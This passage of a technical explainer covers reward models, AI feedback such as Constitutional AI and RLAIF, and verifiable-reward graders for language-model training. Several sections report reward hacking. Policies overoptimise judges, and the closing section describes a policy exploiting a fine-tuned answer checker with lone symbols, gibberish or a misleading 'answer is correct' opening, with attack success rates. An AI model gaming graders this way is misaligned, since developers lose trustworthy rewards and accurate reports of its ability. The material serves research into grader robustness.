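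On the fixed test, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly better than a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave only a score (89.3 against 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement). A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, below both. The 8-billion-parameter judge wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning, so it would need 1.7 times as much computation as the 14-billion-parameter judge to evaluate a 500-token response.

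In policy training, every judge without reasoning eventually led to overoptimisation, although larger ones delayed it. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the policies' gold scores kept rising. However, the policies reached those high scores by writing text that the gold judge wrongly rated highly, so the scores aren't evidence of better responses.

The reasoning judges in that comparison had also first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. When the team trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, policies trained against them overoptimised much as they had against judges that didn't reason. This happened even though the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge almost as well without the imitation step (85.1, against 85.9 with it). The result fits the earlier creative-writing experiments, in which reasoning judges trained by reinforcement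 learning alone usually produced weaker policies than answer-only judges. Developers can also infer less from the more favourable result, because human comparisons seldom come with a full account of the annotator's reasoning for a judge to imitate.

Longer reasoning helped, though with diminishing returns. The table shows 8-billion-parameter judges that learned from shorter or longer versions of the gold judge's reasoning.

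| Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement with the gold judge | Computation for a 500-token response, relative to no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 79.9 | 1.1 times |
| 200 | 86.0 | 1.4 times |
| 982 | 89.3 | 3.0 times |

Policies trained with the first judge overoptimised more than those trained with the second. On average, neither group reached the gold scores that the third judge produced.

The reasoning judges ran on 32 chips, as many as the policy used, for about 120 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would add about $7,700 to the cost of each run. When the team had the judge compare responses in pairs instead, training took about six times as long on the same hardware.

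### Where reasoning pays

Extra reasoning is most likely to help when the judge can find an error by working through the response, for example by redoing the calculation in a proof. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with and without reasoning. Reasoning gave the largest gains per extra token in mathematics and code. On safety and factual knowledge it helped little and sometimes reduced accuracy. A judge can't work out a fact that it never learned. Reasoning also led some judges to weigh irrelevant considerations. Larger judges had less to gain because they were more often right without reasoning.

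J1 shows the same pattern. Using 32 votes raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 70.0% to 76.6% on mathematics pairs, but only from 60.3% to 60.6% on human preferences.

Reasoning looks less promising for judging matters of taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 general language models as judges of creative writing and found almost no correlation between their reasoning ability and their accuracy (r = 0.08). Their accuracy averaged 53.9%, compared with 58.2% for specialised reward models. The judges had no training for the task, so the result doesn't rule out that reasoning could help with judging taste.

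Reasoning may be more valuable in very small judges. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Giving the non-reasoning judges examples, criteria, reference answers or several votes generally didn't make them as accurate as the reasoning ones.

A developer can also save money by having the judge reason about only some responses. In the 500-token example, reasoning about a fifth of the responses would reduce the cost of judging from 5 times the cost of writing the responses to 1.8 times. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes a model that can either give a quick score or reason first, and *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) trains a judge to answer briefly on easy cases and at length on complex ones.

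Zhang and colleagues instead train a separate router to decide when to switch reasoning on while keeping the average cost within a budget. A router trained on early responses could choose poorly or exceed the budget as the policy changes, so they optimise both accuracy and cost for the worst case among all distributions of examples within a set KL divergence of the training data.

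## How far can AI feedback replace human comparisons?

In AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the human annotator in comparing two responses to a prompt. In the main controlled experiment, policies trained on AI labels did about as well at summaries and ordinary chat as policies trained on human labels, and were better at avoiding harmful replies. How far that result extends depends on the AI labeller's errors, which tend to repeat across labels and so don't average out.

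### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant at Anthropic to handle harmful requests without people labelling harmful responses. They wrote 16 short principles instead. Under one of them, the labeller picks the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

Training had two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered harmful prompts, criticised each answer in light of a principle, and rewrote it. In one example, the model recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then rewrote the answer to advise against it. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

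In the second stage, this model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a separate language model picked the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle. This produced 182,831 AI comparisons. The team added 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained one reward model on both sets, and then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

AI labels made up 57% of the comparisons. Human labels in their place would have cost about $183,000 at $1 each. People still wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and crowdworkers made about 18,400 comparisons to test the trained models. The principles also made it cheaper to change the aim of training. When policies overreacted to harmful prompts, the team rewrote some of the principles. A developer relying on human labels might have had to pay for a new round of annotation.

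Crowdworkers rated the resulting policy as more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. But this result partly reflects a change in instructions. Bai's team told the crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were harmless. The annotators who supplied the older labels had no such instruction and probably often rewarded evasion. With the new instructions, people might have produced labels as good as the model's.

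AI labels didn't prevent overoptimisation either. Policies trained for too long gave harsh replies or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### From a labelling prompt to a reward

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) also replaced the human labels for helpfulness. Their prompt gives the AI labeller instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then the text with its two candidate responses. For summaries, the prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", so the next token should be 1 or 2. The developer takes the probabilities the labeller gives to these two tokens, rather than having it choose one, and rescales them to add up to 100%. For example, probabilities of 0.48 and 0.12 become 80% and 20%.

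The developer then gives the labeller the same pair in the opposite order and averages the two results. Suppose response A gets 80% when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. The average is 55%, a weak preference for A. A labeller that gave 80% to whichever response came first would produce an average of 50%. Swapping the order prevents a false preference in that case, but the average still doesn't show which response is better.

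A developer can have the AI labeller first explain which response is better, then add that explanation to the prompt and ask for a verdict. With basic instructions, this raised agreement with human choices by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points on each of the three tasks that Lee's team tried. Worked examples were less reliable. On summaries, adding eight of them to the prompt lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

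The averaged probability p that A is better is a soft label. The reward model can learn from it directly:

loss = −p · log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) · log sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))

This loss is lowest when r(A) − r(B) = log(p/(1 − p)). The target difference is 0.2 for a 55% label, 1.4 for 80% and 4.6 for 99%. With a hard label of 100%, the loss keeps falling as the two scores move further apart. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. When their labeller reasoned first, its probabilities were almost always near 0% or 100%, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target difference at 0.4. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

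The alternative is to skip the reward model and have the labeller score each response during reinforcement learning. Lee's team asked the labeller for a rating from 1 to 10, took a probability-weighted average as in the earlier gpt-oss-120b experiment, and rescaled it to between −1 and 1. Direct scoring avoids the problem of a reward model trained on an earlier policy's responses, but it needs more calls to the labeller. Labelling the 92,000 pairs of summaries in both orders takes 184,000 calls, not counting any reasoning. Training ran for eight passes through about 117,000 posts, so scoring one summary per post in each pass would take about 935,000 calls.

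### AI labels compared with human labels

Lee and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 models, with the Extra-Small (XS) version for the policies and reward models and the Large version as the labeller. They used three public sets of human comparisons, covering summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each set, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM 2's labels for the same pairs, then trained a policy against each reward model. People then ranked the policies' responses without knowing which labels had been used.

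| How often people preferred the first policy | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against starting policy | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against starting policy | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Summaries from both trained policies averaged just over 160 characters, compared with 132 from the starting policy. To adjust for this, the team fitted a curve that predicts which of two summaries wins from the ratio of their lengths, then used its prediction for equal lengths. The adjustment removed more than half of each trained policy's lead over the starting policy. The AI labels did not encourage longer summaries any more than the human labels did.

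The two trained policies showed no statistically significant difference, but this doesn't establish that they were equally good. The team's human evaluations covered about 2,000 prompts in all. If the 50% figure for summaries came from 300 of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 56%.

AI labels did better than human labels on harmless dialogue. Evaluators marked 88% of replies from the policy trained on AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the starting policy. The instructions that complicate Bai's comparison probably don't explain this gap, because an evasive reply would normally count as harmless in this evaluation.

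Reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human comparisons more accurately than those trained on AI labels on summaries (79.3% against 74.2%), helpfulness (76.0% against 67.8%) and harmlessness (72.1% against 69.7%). From these scores alone, a developer would have expected human labels to work better. But the models trained on human labels had an advantage because the test used the same kind of labels. Some of their extra accuracy may have come from predicting annotators' habits that don't affect the quality of a policy.

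Lee's team also read through the summaries and found that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age the post never gave, while the one trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences. But when annotators ranked 70 examples blind, their rankings showed no significant difference between the two policies' summaries in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

### Feedback or imitation of a stronger model?

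In many open recipes for AI feedback, a weaker model such as GPT-3.5 writes the example answers that the policy first imitates, and a stronger one such as GPT-4 then supplies the feedback. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) found that virtually all the improvement from reinforcement learning came from this difference in strength. Training the policy only to imitate GPT-4's answers worked better than the existing recipes. The gains from feedback also varied a good deal with the base model, the labeller and the method of evaluation.

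The main experiment in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* is open to the same objection. Its labeller was much larger than its policy, and the team didn't compare AI feedback with training the policy to imitate the labeller's own responses. But they also tested direct scoring on helpful dialogue, using one checkpoint as both the labeller and the starting policy. Evaluators preferred the trained policy's responses 66% of the time. The policy had no stronger model to copy in this experiment, so copying can't be the whole explanation.

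The cheapest first step for a developer with access to a much stronger model is probably to have that model write answers for the policy to imitate. Reinforcement learning from feedback is worth its cost only if it improves on that result.

### What an AI label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI comparison of two summaries cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The AI figure uses GPT-4's prices in September 2023, which were $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written. The prompt averaged 830 tokens and the explanation 61, and the labeller judged each pair in both orders:

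AI label: 2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

The human figure comes from Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged about $0.11 per 50 words. The post and its two summaries averaged 304 words:

human label: 304 × $0.11 / 50 = $0.67

At these prices, the 92,000 pairs of summaries would cost about $5,300 with AI labels and $61,500 with human ones.

The AI figure isn't what the team paid, because PaLM 2 did the labelling. The estimate includes the cost of processing the prompt once for each order of the responses, but the AI labeller processes it again, together with the explanation, before giving its verdict. Charging full price for that second pass raises the cost of an AI label to $0.11, which makes a human label 6 times as expensive rather than 12. The estimate also leaves out annotator training and the higher pay of experts, which would make human labels more expensive,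 as well as the work of setting up the AI labelling.

Lambert (2026) puts the cost of an AI label at less than $0.01, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example. The label in Lee's estimate would cost less than a cent only if token prices were below 18% of those used in the estimate. At those lower prices, if a judge wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, as in the earlier example, a comparison in both orders would cost about 5 cents. That is still a twentieth of Lambert's lowest human price.

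### How strong does the labeller have to be?

Larger labellers agreed with people more often. The table shows the results on summaries.

| Labeller | Agreement with human choices | Pairs where it chose the same position in both orders | Position it usually favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% | First |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% | Second |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | Second |

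Lee's team compares the AI labeller's 78% agreement with human annotators to an agreement rate of 73% to 77% between people. The comparison favours the labeller, because the team tested the labeller only on pairs where the human annotator had been confident, while the rate between people covers the whole dataset.

The XS labeller's choice followed the order of the summaries on more than half of the pairs. Even so, evaluators preferred the policy trained with a reward model based on its labels to the starting policy 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the Large labeller. Adjusting for length brought both figures to 59%.

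A likely reason is that the reward model scores each response on its own, so it can't learn to favour the second position. Errors caused by position therefore act as noise, and training averages out much of it. The reward model trained on XS labels predicted human choices with 66.4% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for the labels themselves, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs. With the Large labeller, the reward model was less accurate than its labels.

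Direct scoring by the XS labeller worked even better. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the starting policy 74% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length. They also preferred it to a policy trained with a reward model built from XS labels 60% of the time (56% adjusted). Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model lost some of the labeller's information and became out of date as the policy changed. Scoring one response at a time also avoids position bias, which may matter a great deal for a labeller this small.

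A labeller's agreement with people is evidently a poor guide to how useful it will be. A 15-point gap in agreement between the Large and XS labellers made no clear difference to the policy. But when the team trained two policies on labels from the Large model with different prompts, one with 76.1% agreement and the other with 78.0%, evaluators preferred the second policy 59% of the time (55% adjusted). The team acknowledges that one pair of policies is little evidence.

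Other researchers have asked how far a strong model can surpass a weak labeller. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI called this weak-to-strong generalisation in 2023, when they trained GPT-4 on labels from much smaller models. GPT-4 usually did better than the smaller models, but it gained much less as a reward model than on standard language tasks. The survey *Large Language Models Post-training* (2025) describes later work that uses ensembles to make the approach more robust. In a variant called easy-to-hard generalisation, a reward model learns from examples that people can check and then helps to supervise a more capable model on harder tasks.

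None of this gives a fixed ratio of labeller size to policy size. The labeller has to detect real differences between the policy's current responses, and Song's experiments on the generation-verification gap showed that this gets harder as the policy improves, so a small labeller that is good enough for the first round of training may not be by the third.

### Biases that a policy can learn

If an AI judge favours some property of the response itself, such as its length or its similarity to the judge's own writing, that preference passes into the reward model, whereas position bias does not. Lambert lists self-preference, the tendency to favour text like the judge's own, among the known faults of AI judges, along with inconsistent verdicts. Swapping the order of the responses doesn't correct self-preference, because the judge favours the same text in either position.

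Training can greatly amplify a slight preference in the labels. Suppose a labeller chooses a warm tone over a plain one 55% of the time when the responses are otherwise equally good. A reward model that learns this preference exactly scores the warm response 0.2 higher. By the earlier formula for the ideal policy, with β = 0.1, a policy that initially used both tones equally often will use the warm one 7.4 times as often as the plain one, or in 88% of its responses. Human labels with the same preference would have the same effect. The risk with AI labels is that one model supplies all of them, so there are no other annotators whose preferences might offset its own.

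Lee and colleagues warn that a policy may amplify the biases of its labeller. For high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment, they recommend treating labels from trained human experts as the gold standard.

Errors that the labeller shares with the policy are harder to detect. If both learned the same wrong date during pretraining, the labeller may rate an answer with that date above a correct one, and reinforcement learning then makes the error more common. A third model from the same family may also miss the error, and policies can get undeservedly high scores even from a separate gold judge, as the gpt-oss-120b experiment showed. Human evaluation is therefore still useful when all the training labels come from a model, and both Bai's team and Lee's team relied on it for their main results.

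### Noisy people, biased models

Lambert describes human labels as high-noise and low-bias, and AI labels as low-noise and high-bias. He doesn't cite a direct test of this rule of thumb, and the evidence is better for some parts of it than for others.

The agreement rates given earlier are strong evidence that human labels are noisy. A developer can reduce this noise by paying for several labels per comparison and taking the majority. If each label independently has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 84% of the time with 5 labels and 95% of the time with 15.

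Averaging repeated AI verdicts on the same pair mostly fails to improve accuracy. Lee's team sampled several explanations per pair from the Large labeller and averaged the resulting verdicts. If the errors had been independent, 16 samples should have done much better than 4, but the results differed by no more than 0.4 points. All the averages were also worse than the single verdict based on the labeller's most likely explanation, which agreed with people 78.0% of the time. The averages of 16 fell from 76.2% to 72.8% as the sampling became more random. The J1 judges described earlier also gained little from 32 votes. These results support the claim that an AI labeller's errors are mostly systematic. "Low noise" describes small labellers less accurately, because their verdicts often change with the order of the responses.

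The claim that human labels have little bias is the weakest part of the rule. Human labels lengthened the summaries in Lee's experiment as much as AI labels did. Anthropic's annotators probably rewarded evasive answers, and the annotators in Saunders's experiment missed most of the planted flaws. Whether the claim holds also depends on the goal. If the goal is to give people the responses they would choose, their own choices can hardly be far off on average. But if the goal is accurate medical advice, an annotator who can't recognise a wrong dose may be as biased as a model.

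The law from Aouad's team, in which the gain grows with √log M, allows a rough estimate of the trade-off between price and bias. For $10,000, a developer can buy 10,000 human labels at $1 each or a million AI labels at $0.01 each. If both sources measure the same thing, the gain from the AI labels is 22% higher. If the AI labels instead reveal a reward whose correlation with the human one is ρ, and both rewards follow normal distributions, selecting responses by the AI reward delivers only a fraction ρ of the gain. AI labels are then the better purchase if ρ is above 1/1.22, or 0.82.

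At this correlation, the AI reward ranks two random responses in the same order as the human reward with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, or about 80%. Measured agreement with single human labels would be lower because those labels are noisy. If each label has an 84% chance of matching the general preference, as estimated earlier from Ouyang's data, an AI labeller at the break-even point would match about 71% of them.

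With the best prompt for each task, Lee and colleagues measured agreement of 78.0% on summaries, 72.1% on harmlessness and 69.1% on helpfulness. The figure for summaries is well above the break-even point, though it covers only the pairs that people found clear. The other two are close to break-even. The calculation assumes a gain that human labels would deliver only if they were noiseless, so the true break-even point is probably somewhat lower. But the calculation also ignores overoptimisation, which makes a systematic error more harmful the harder the policy is trained. AI labels look better when expert human labels are priced at $10 or more each, but the AI labeller's judgement is also most doubtful on expert work.

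### Developers' choices in 2025 and 2026

Many published training recipes now include AI feedback. Lambert names Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, SmolLM 3 from Hugging Face and NVIDIA's Nemotron models among the open models trained with it, in some cases together with human labels.

According to Lambert, AI labels haven't fully replaced human ones. *RLTHF* (2025), for instance, starts with AI labels and has people correct the ones the model probably got wrong. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data is unknown for the latest models from the largest companies.

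## When can a program grade the answers instead?

For some tasks, a program can mark each response right or wrong, so no human or AI labeller has to judge which response is better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses these marks as rewards, without a reward model. Each mark costs almost nothing, but somebody has to supply the problems, reference answers or tests, and a policy can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

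### Four kinds of automatic grader

An answer matcher finds the final answer in a response and compares it with a reference answer. Developers ask the policy to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box at the end, so that it is easy to find. The matcher then normalises both answers so that "0.5", "0.50" and "1/2" count as the same number. Simple matchers compare the answers character by character. Better ones parse them as formulas and use algebra software to test whether the formulas are equal. Neither kind checks the working, so a response with two mistakes that cancel out gets full marks.

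Unit tests run the policy's program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the right ones. Passing shows only that the program works on those inputs. If no test includes a repeated number, a sorting program that deletes repeats will pass. Adding tests helps. If each test has an independent 10% chance of exposing a certain bug, 20 tests miss it 12% of the time and 50 tests miss it 0.5%. But tests written by one person often miss the same bugs. Tests can also reject correct programs by being too strict, for example by requiring an error message whose wording the task never specified.

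A proof checker accepts a proof written in a formal language such as Lean only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. Wrong proofs almost never pass. Mistakes are more likely in the statement of the theorem, which someone has to translate from ordinary mathematics. If the translation includes conditions that no number can satisfy, the statement is trivially true, and the policy earns a reward without proving the original theorem.

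Constraint checkers test whether a response follows explicit instructions, such as a minimum word count, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Each type of constraint needs its own short function, which developers can reuse across prompts. These functions don't measure quality, so a nonsensical response will pass a word-count check if it is the right length.

### Tülu 3

The term RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models. The developers kept the usual RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, and replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The prompts, about 30,000 in total, were school and competition mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints. Training started from models already trained with DPO.

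| Benchmark | 8 billion, before | 8 billion, after | 70 billion, before | 70 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval (stated constraints) | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Average of 12 benchmarks | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The gains were small and mostly limited to the skills that the graders checked. Training with an accurate mathematics grader can still harm abilities that the grader doesn't test, and the smaller model's safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. In experiments with a weaker KL penalty, the policies' average scores usually fell.

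The team also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward. This gave worse results on GSM8K and made the average across benchmarks noisier. However, starting PPO's value model from a reward model worked better than starting it from the DPO model.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed that verifiable rewards could produce much larger gains. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, without first teaching it to imitate example answers. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were in the required format. Single-attempt accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

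Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, or about 5.3 million responses in all. Having people judge each response for $1, the low end of Lambert's range for a comparison, would have cost $5.3 million. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the run at $202,000.

The company gave two reasons for not using a learned reward model on reasoning tasks. It had found that policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them would take more computation and complicate the process. *DeepSeek-R1* supports the first reason with a training run in which the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. But that run used a reward model for helpfulness, trained on questions that didn't involve reasoning. It shows that optimising for helpfulness can damage programming ability, but it is weaker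 evidence about reward models trained to recognise correct solutions, like the ones in *Does RLHF Scale?*, which did improve reasoning modestly.

DeepSeek still used reward models for R1, the successor to R1-Zero, because R1 also had to handle requests that no program can grade. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The helpfulness model had the same architecture as the policy and learned from 66,000 comparisons that another DeepSeek model had labelled. In the final round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

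| Type of prompt in R1's reinforcement learning | Number | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Answer matcher |
| Programming competitions | 17,000 | Hidden tests |
| Bug fixing | 8,000 | Unit tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Multiple-choice key |
| Logic | 15,000 | Multiple-choice key or answer matcher |
| Helpfulness | 66,000 | Reward model |
| Harmlessness | 12,000 | Reward model |

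DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Nearly half of R1's training prompts still depended on a reward model, even though R1 is the best-known example of training without one.

### What people still have to write

Running a grader takes little compute. DeepSeek's rule-based graders used no GPU memory. Tests can be slow, so the company ran them while other parts of the system were generating and scoring responses. Policy training is fairly cheap for smaller models. The final reinforcement learning run in *Tulu 3* took 65 hours on 8 GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 46 hours on 256 GPUs for a 405-billion-parameter one. At $2 per GPU-hour, those runs would cost about $1,000 and $24,000.

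Writing problems that a program can grade can cost far more than the computing needed to train on them. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 88,000 such problems. If an AI trainer earning the average $31 an hour took half an hour to write each problem and its answer, the set would cost about $1.4 million. If each took an hour at Mercor's average rate of $111, the set would cost $9.8 million. DeepSeek's whole computing bill for R1 and R1-Zero was $294,000. The company avoided most of the writing by collecting existing exam questions, competition problems and bug reports, but a developer who wants to train on tax advice or chip design may have no such collection.

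Even existing problems can lack a usable grader. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming competition sites that don't publish their tests. It had a language model write programs that generate test inputs, including very large ones to catch slow solutions. It then checked the tests against people's past submissions, discarding any test that a submission known to be correct failed and keeping only the remaining tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions. This reuses work that people had already done, but the tests may miss mistakes that a policy makes and no human competitor made.

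Bug-fixing tasks need more preparation. The developer has to supply a faulty version of the software, a description of the problem and tests that fail until the policy fixes the bug. The software also has to run reliably in an isolated environment, because a test that fails at random will sometimes reject a correct repair.

Unlike human comparisons, reference answers and tests don't go out of date when the policy changes. The Tülu 3 experiments on GSM8K used each of the 7,473 training problems about 13 times. But a problem becomes less useful as the policy improves, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group of responses. If a policy solves a problem 99% of the time, all 16 responses in a group will be correct 85% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. It also learns nothing from problems it never solves. A developer therefore needs new, harder problems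 as training goes on, and experts who can write them are expensive.

Language models can write the problems too. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, had gpt-oss-120b write 382,920 graduate-level problems on topics from standard subject lists in mathematics and physics. The same model filtered the problems and answered each one eight times. The team kept a problem only if at least five of its answers were equivalent, and used that answer as the reference. This left 248,748 problems. Training on them raised the scores of four policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters by 7 to 18 points on a test that requires answers such as matrices and inequalities.

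No person wrote reference answers for this training set. But if gpt-oss-120b makes the same mistake in five of its eight answers, that mistake becomes the reference answer, and training rewards it and rejects the correct one.

### The arithmetic of grader error

Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 to responses it passes and 0 to the rest. Let p be the share of the policy's responses that are correct, f the share of wrong responses that pass, and g the share of correct responses that fail. The average reward is then:

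expected reward = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − f − g)

Suppose 10% of the policy's answers are correct (p = 0.1), and the grader passes 5% of wrong answers (f = 0.05) and rejects 10% of correct ones (g = 0.1). Correct answers that pass then make up 9% of all answers and wrong ones that pass make up 4.5%, so one rewarded answer in three is wrong. If the policy improves to p = 0.5, about one rewarded answer in 19 is wrong with the same grader.

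The average reward still rises with accuracy as long as f + g is less than 1. In the example, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.85 points to the average reward instead of 1. If errors are unrelated to a response's content, they weaken the training signal, but it still favors correct answers. At p = 0.1, the developer needs about 1.8 times as many graded responses as with a perfect grader to measure a small improvement with the same precision. At p = 0.5 the factor is only 1.4, so random errors do more harm when the policy is weak.

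False positives also affect problems that are too hard for the policy. If each wrong response has a 5% chance of passing (f = 0.05), a group of 16 wrong responses has a 56% chance of containing at least one that passes. GRPO will then make any wrong response that passed more likely. If the errors are random, these updates favour different wrong answers each time and largely cancel out over many problems.

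Systematic errors don't cancel out. Suppose the grader always passes a certain meaningless pattern, which the policy writes once in 1,000 responses. On a hard problem, the policy finds the correct answer once in a million responses. Both earn a reward of 1, so by the earlier formula for the ideal policy, training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and the pattern remains 1,000 times as common as the correct answer. The pattern also works on every other problem, so training reinforces it there too. On a fixed test set, this flaw might add only 0.1 percentage points to f.

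Systematic false failures have a different effect. If a matcher can't parse matrices, every response to a matrix problem scores 0 and the policy learns nothing from that problem. If the matcher accepts only one way of writing an answer, the policy can learn to write it that way. This is usually harmless but uses up training.

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade, but a policy can get them right without knowing the answer. With four options, a policy that knows the answer 10% of the time and otherwise guesses will be right 32.5% of the time, and 69% of its rewarded responses will be guesses. A policy can also work backwards from the options. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, accuracy fell from 69.1% to 62.9% for OpenAI's o3 and from 69.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-235B. Their training worked best without multiple-choice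 questions.

### How often answer matchers are wrong

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used matchers on responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. The reference verdicts came from GPT-4o, which agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. When a matcher accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But the matchers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on the hardest dataset. On a set of general science questions, one of the matchers accepted just 47% of correct answers.

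In the notation above, g was about 0.14 in mathematics and 0.53 in science. The false-pass rate f is harder to infer, because the 99% depends on how many tested answers were correct. If 70% were correct, f could be as high as 2%. At that rate, if a policy were right only 10% of the time, about one in six of the same matcher's rewards could go to wrong answers.

The matchers also rejected more of the correct answers from strong models than from weak ones. Huang's team attributes this to difficult problems that only strong models can solve, because their answers are harder to match. Matchers therefore become less reliable as the policy improves, and so do learned reward models.

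Aggarwal and colleagues give examples of correct answers that a common matcher, math-verify, rejected, including "−4in" where the reference was "−4ni" and a formula that used the letter m where the reference used n. They also collected 200 cases in which math-verify and o3 disagreed about whether two answers were equivalent, 100 accepted only by math-verify and 100 only by o3. Two people checked each case and agreed with each other on 168, and o3 was right in 158 of those.

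The sample contains only disagreements, so these figures don't give either grader's overall error rate. But they show that math-verify made many errors in both directions. People judged 93 of the 168 pairs not equivalent, and o3 was wrong only 10 times, so math-verify must have accepted at least 83 wrong answers. The near-perfect precision that Huang's team measured on short answers evidently can't be assumed for more complicated ones.

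### Language models as answer checkers

A language model can match "3 hours" with "180 minutes" without a rule for converting units. Like Shopee's generative reward model, it only has to compare a response with a reference answer. But the grader is again a learned model, with the weaknesses that DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

Huang and colleagues combined the two kinds of grader. A rule-based matcher checked every answer, and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model rechecked only the ones the matcher rejected. They used this hybrid to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, then repeated the experiment after fine-tuning the small model to check answers better. The table shows the best checkpoint from each run.

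| Grader used in training | Average over six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 41.0 |
| Rule-based matcher | 55.0 |
| Matcher and general model | 57.3 |
| Matcher and fine-tuned model | 55.6 |

Adding the general model increased training time by 25.7% and improved the result by 2.3 points. The improvement was 3.6 points on general science, where the matcher had rejected more than half of the correct answers.

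Fine-tuning made the model a better checker on a fixed test. Among the answers that the matcher had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and fewer of the answers it accepted were wrong. But the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned checker, which would often accept a single opening brace or a long string of gibberish as a correct answer. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy fell.

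The team then tried 13 such tricks on a range of checkers, using 471 problems. The table shows how often three of the tricks got a wrong answer accepted. The misleading opening is a phrase claiming that the answer is correct.

| Checker | Lone symbol | Gibberish | Misleading opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 1.5 billion | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% |
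| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72 billion | 18.9% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| xVerify, 3 billion | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The fine-tuned checker accepted a lone symbol 29.5% of the time, so a policy that solves only 10% of its problems gets more reward by writing the symbol than by trying to answer. The general model accepted lone symbols almost as often, but the policy trained with it didn't exploit this. Huang's team suggests that the policy wasn't strong enough. Chance may also have played a part, since writing a lone symbol takes no skill, but training can reinforce it only if the policy happens to produce one.

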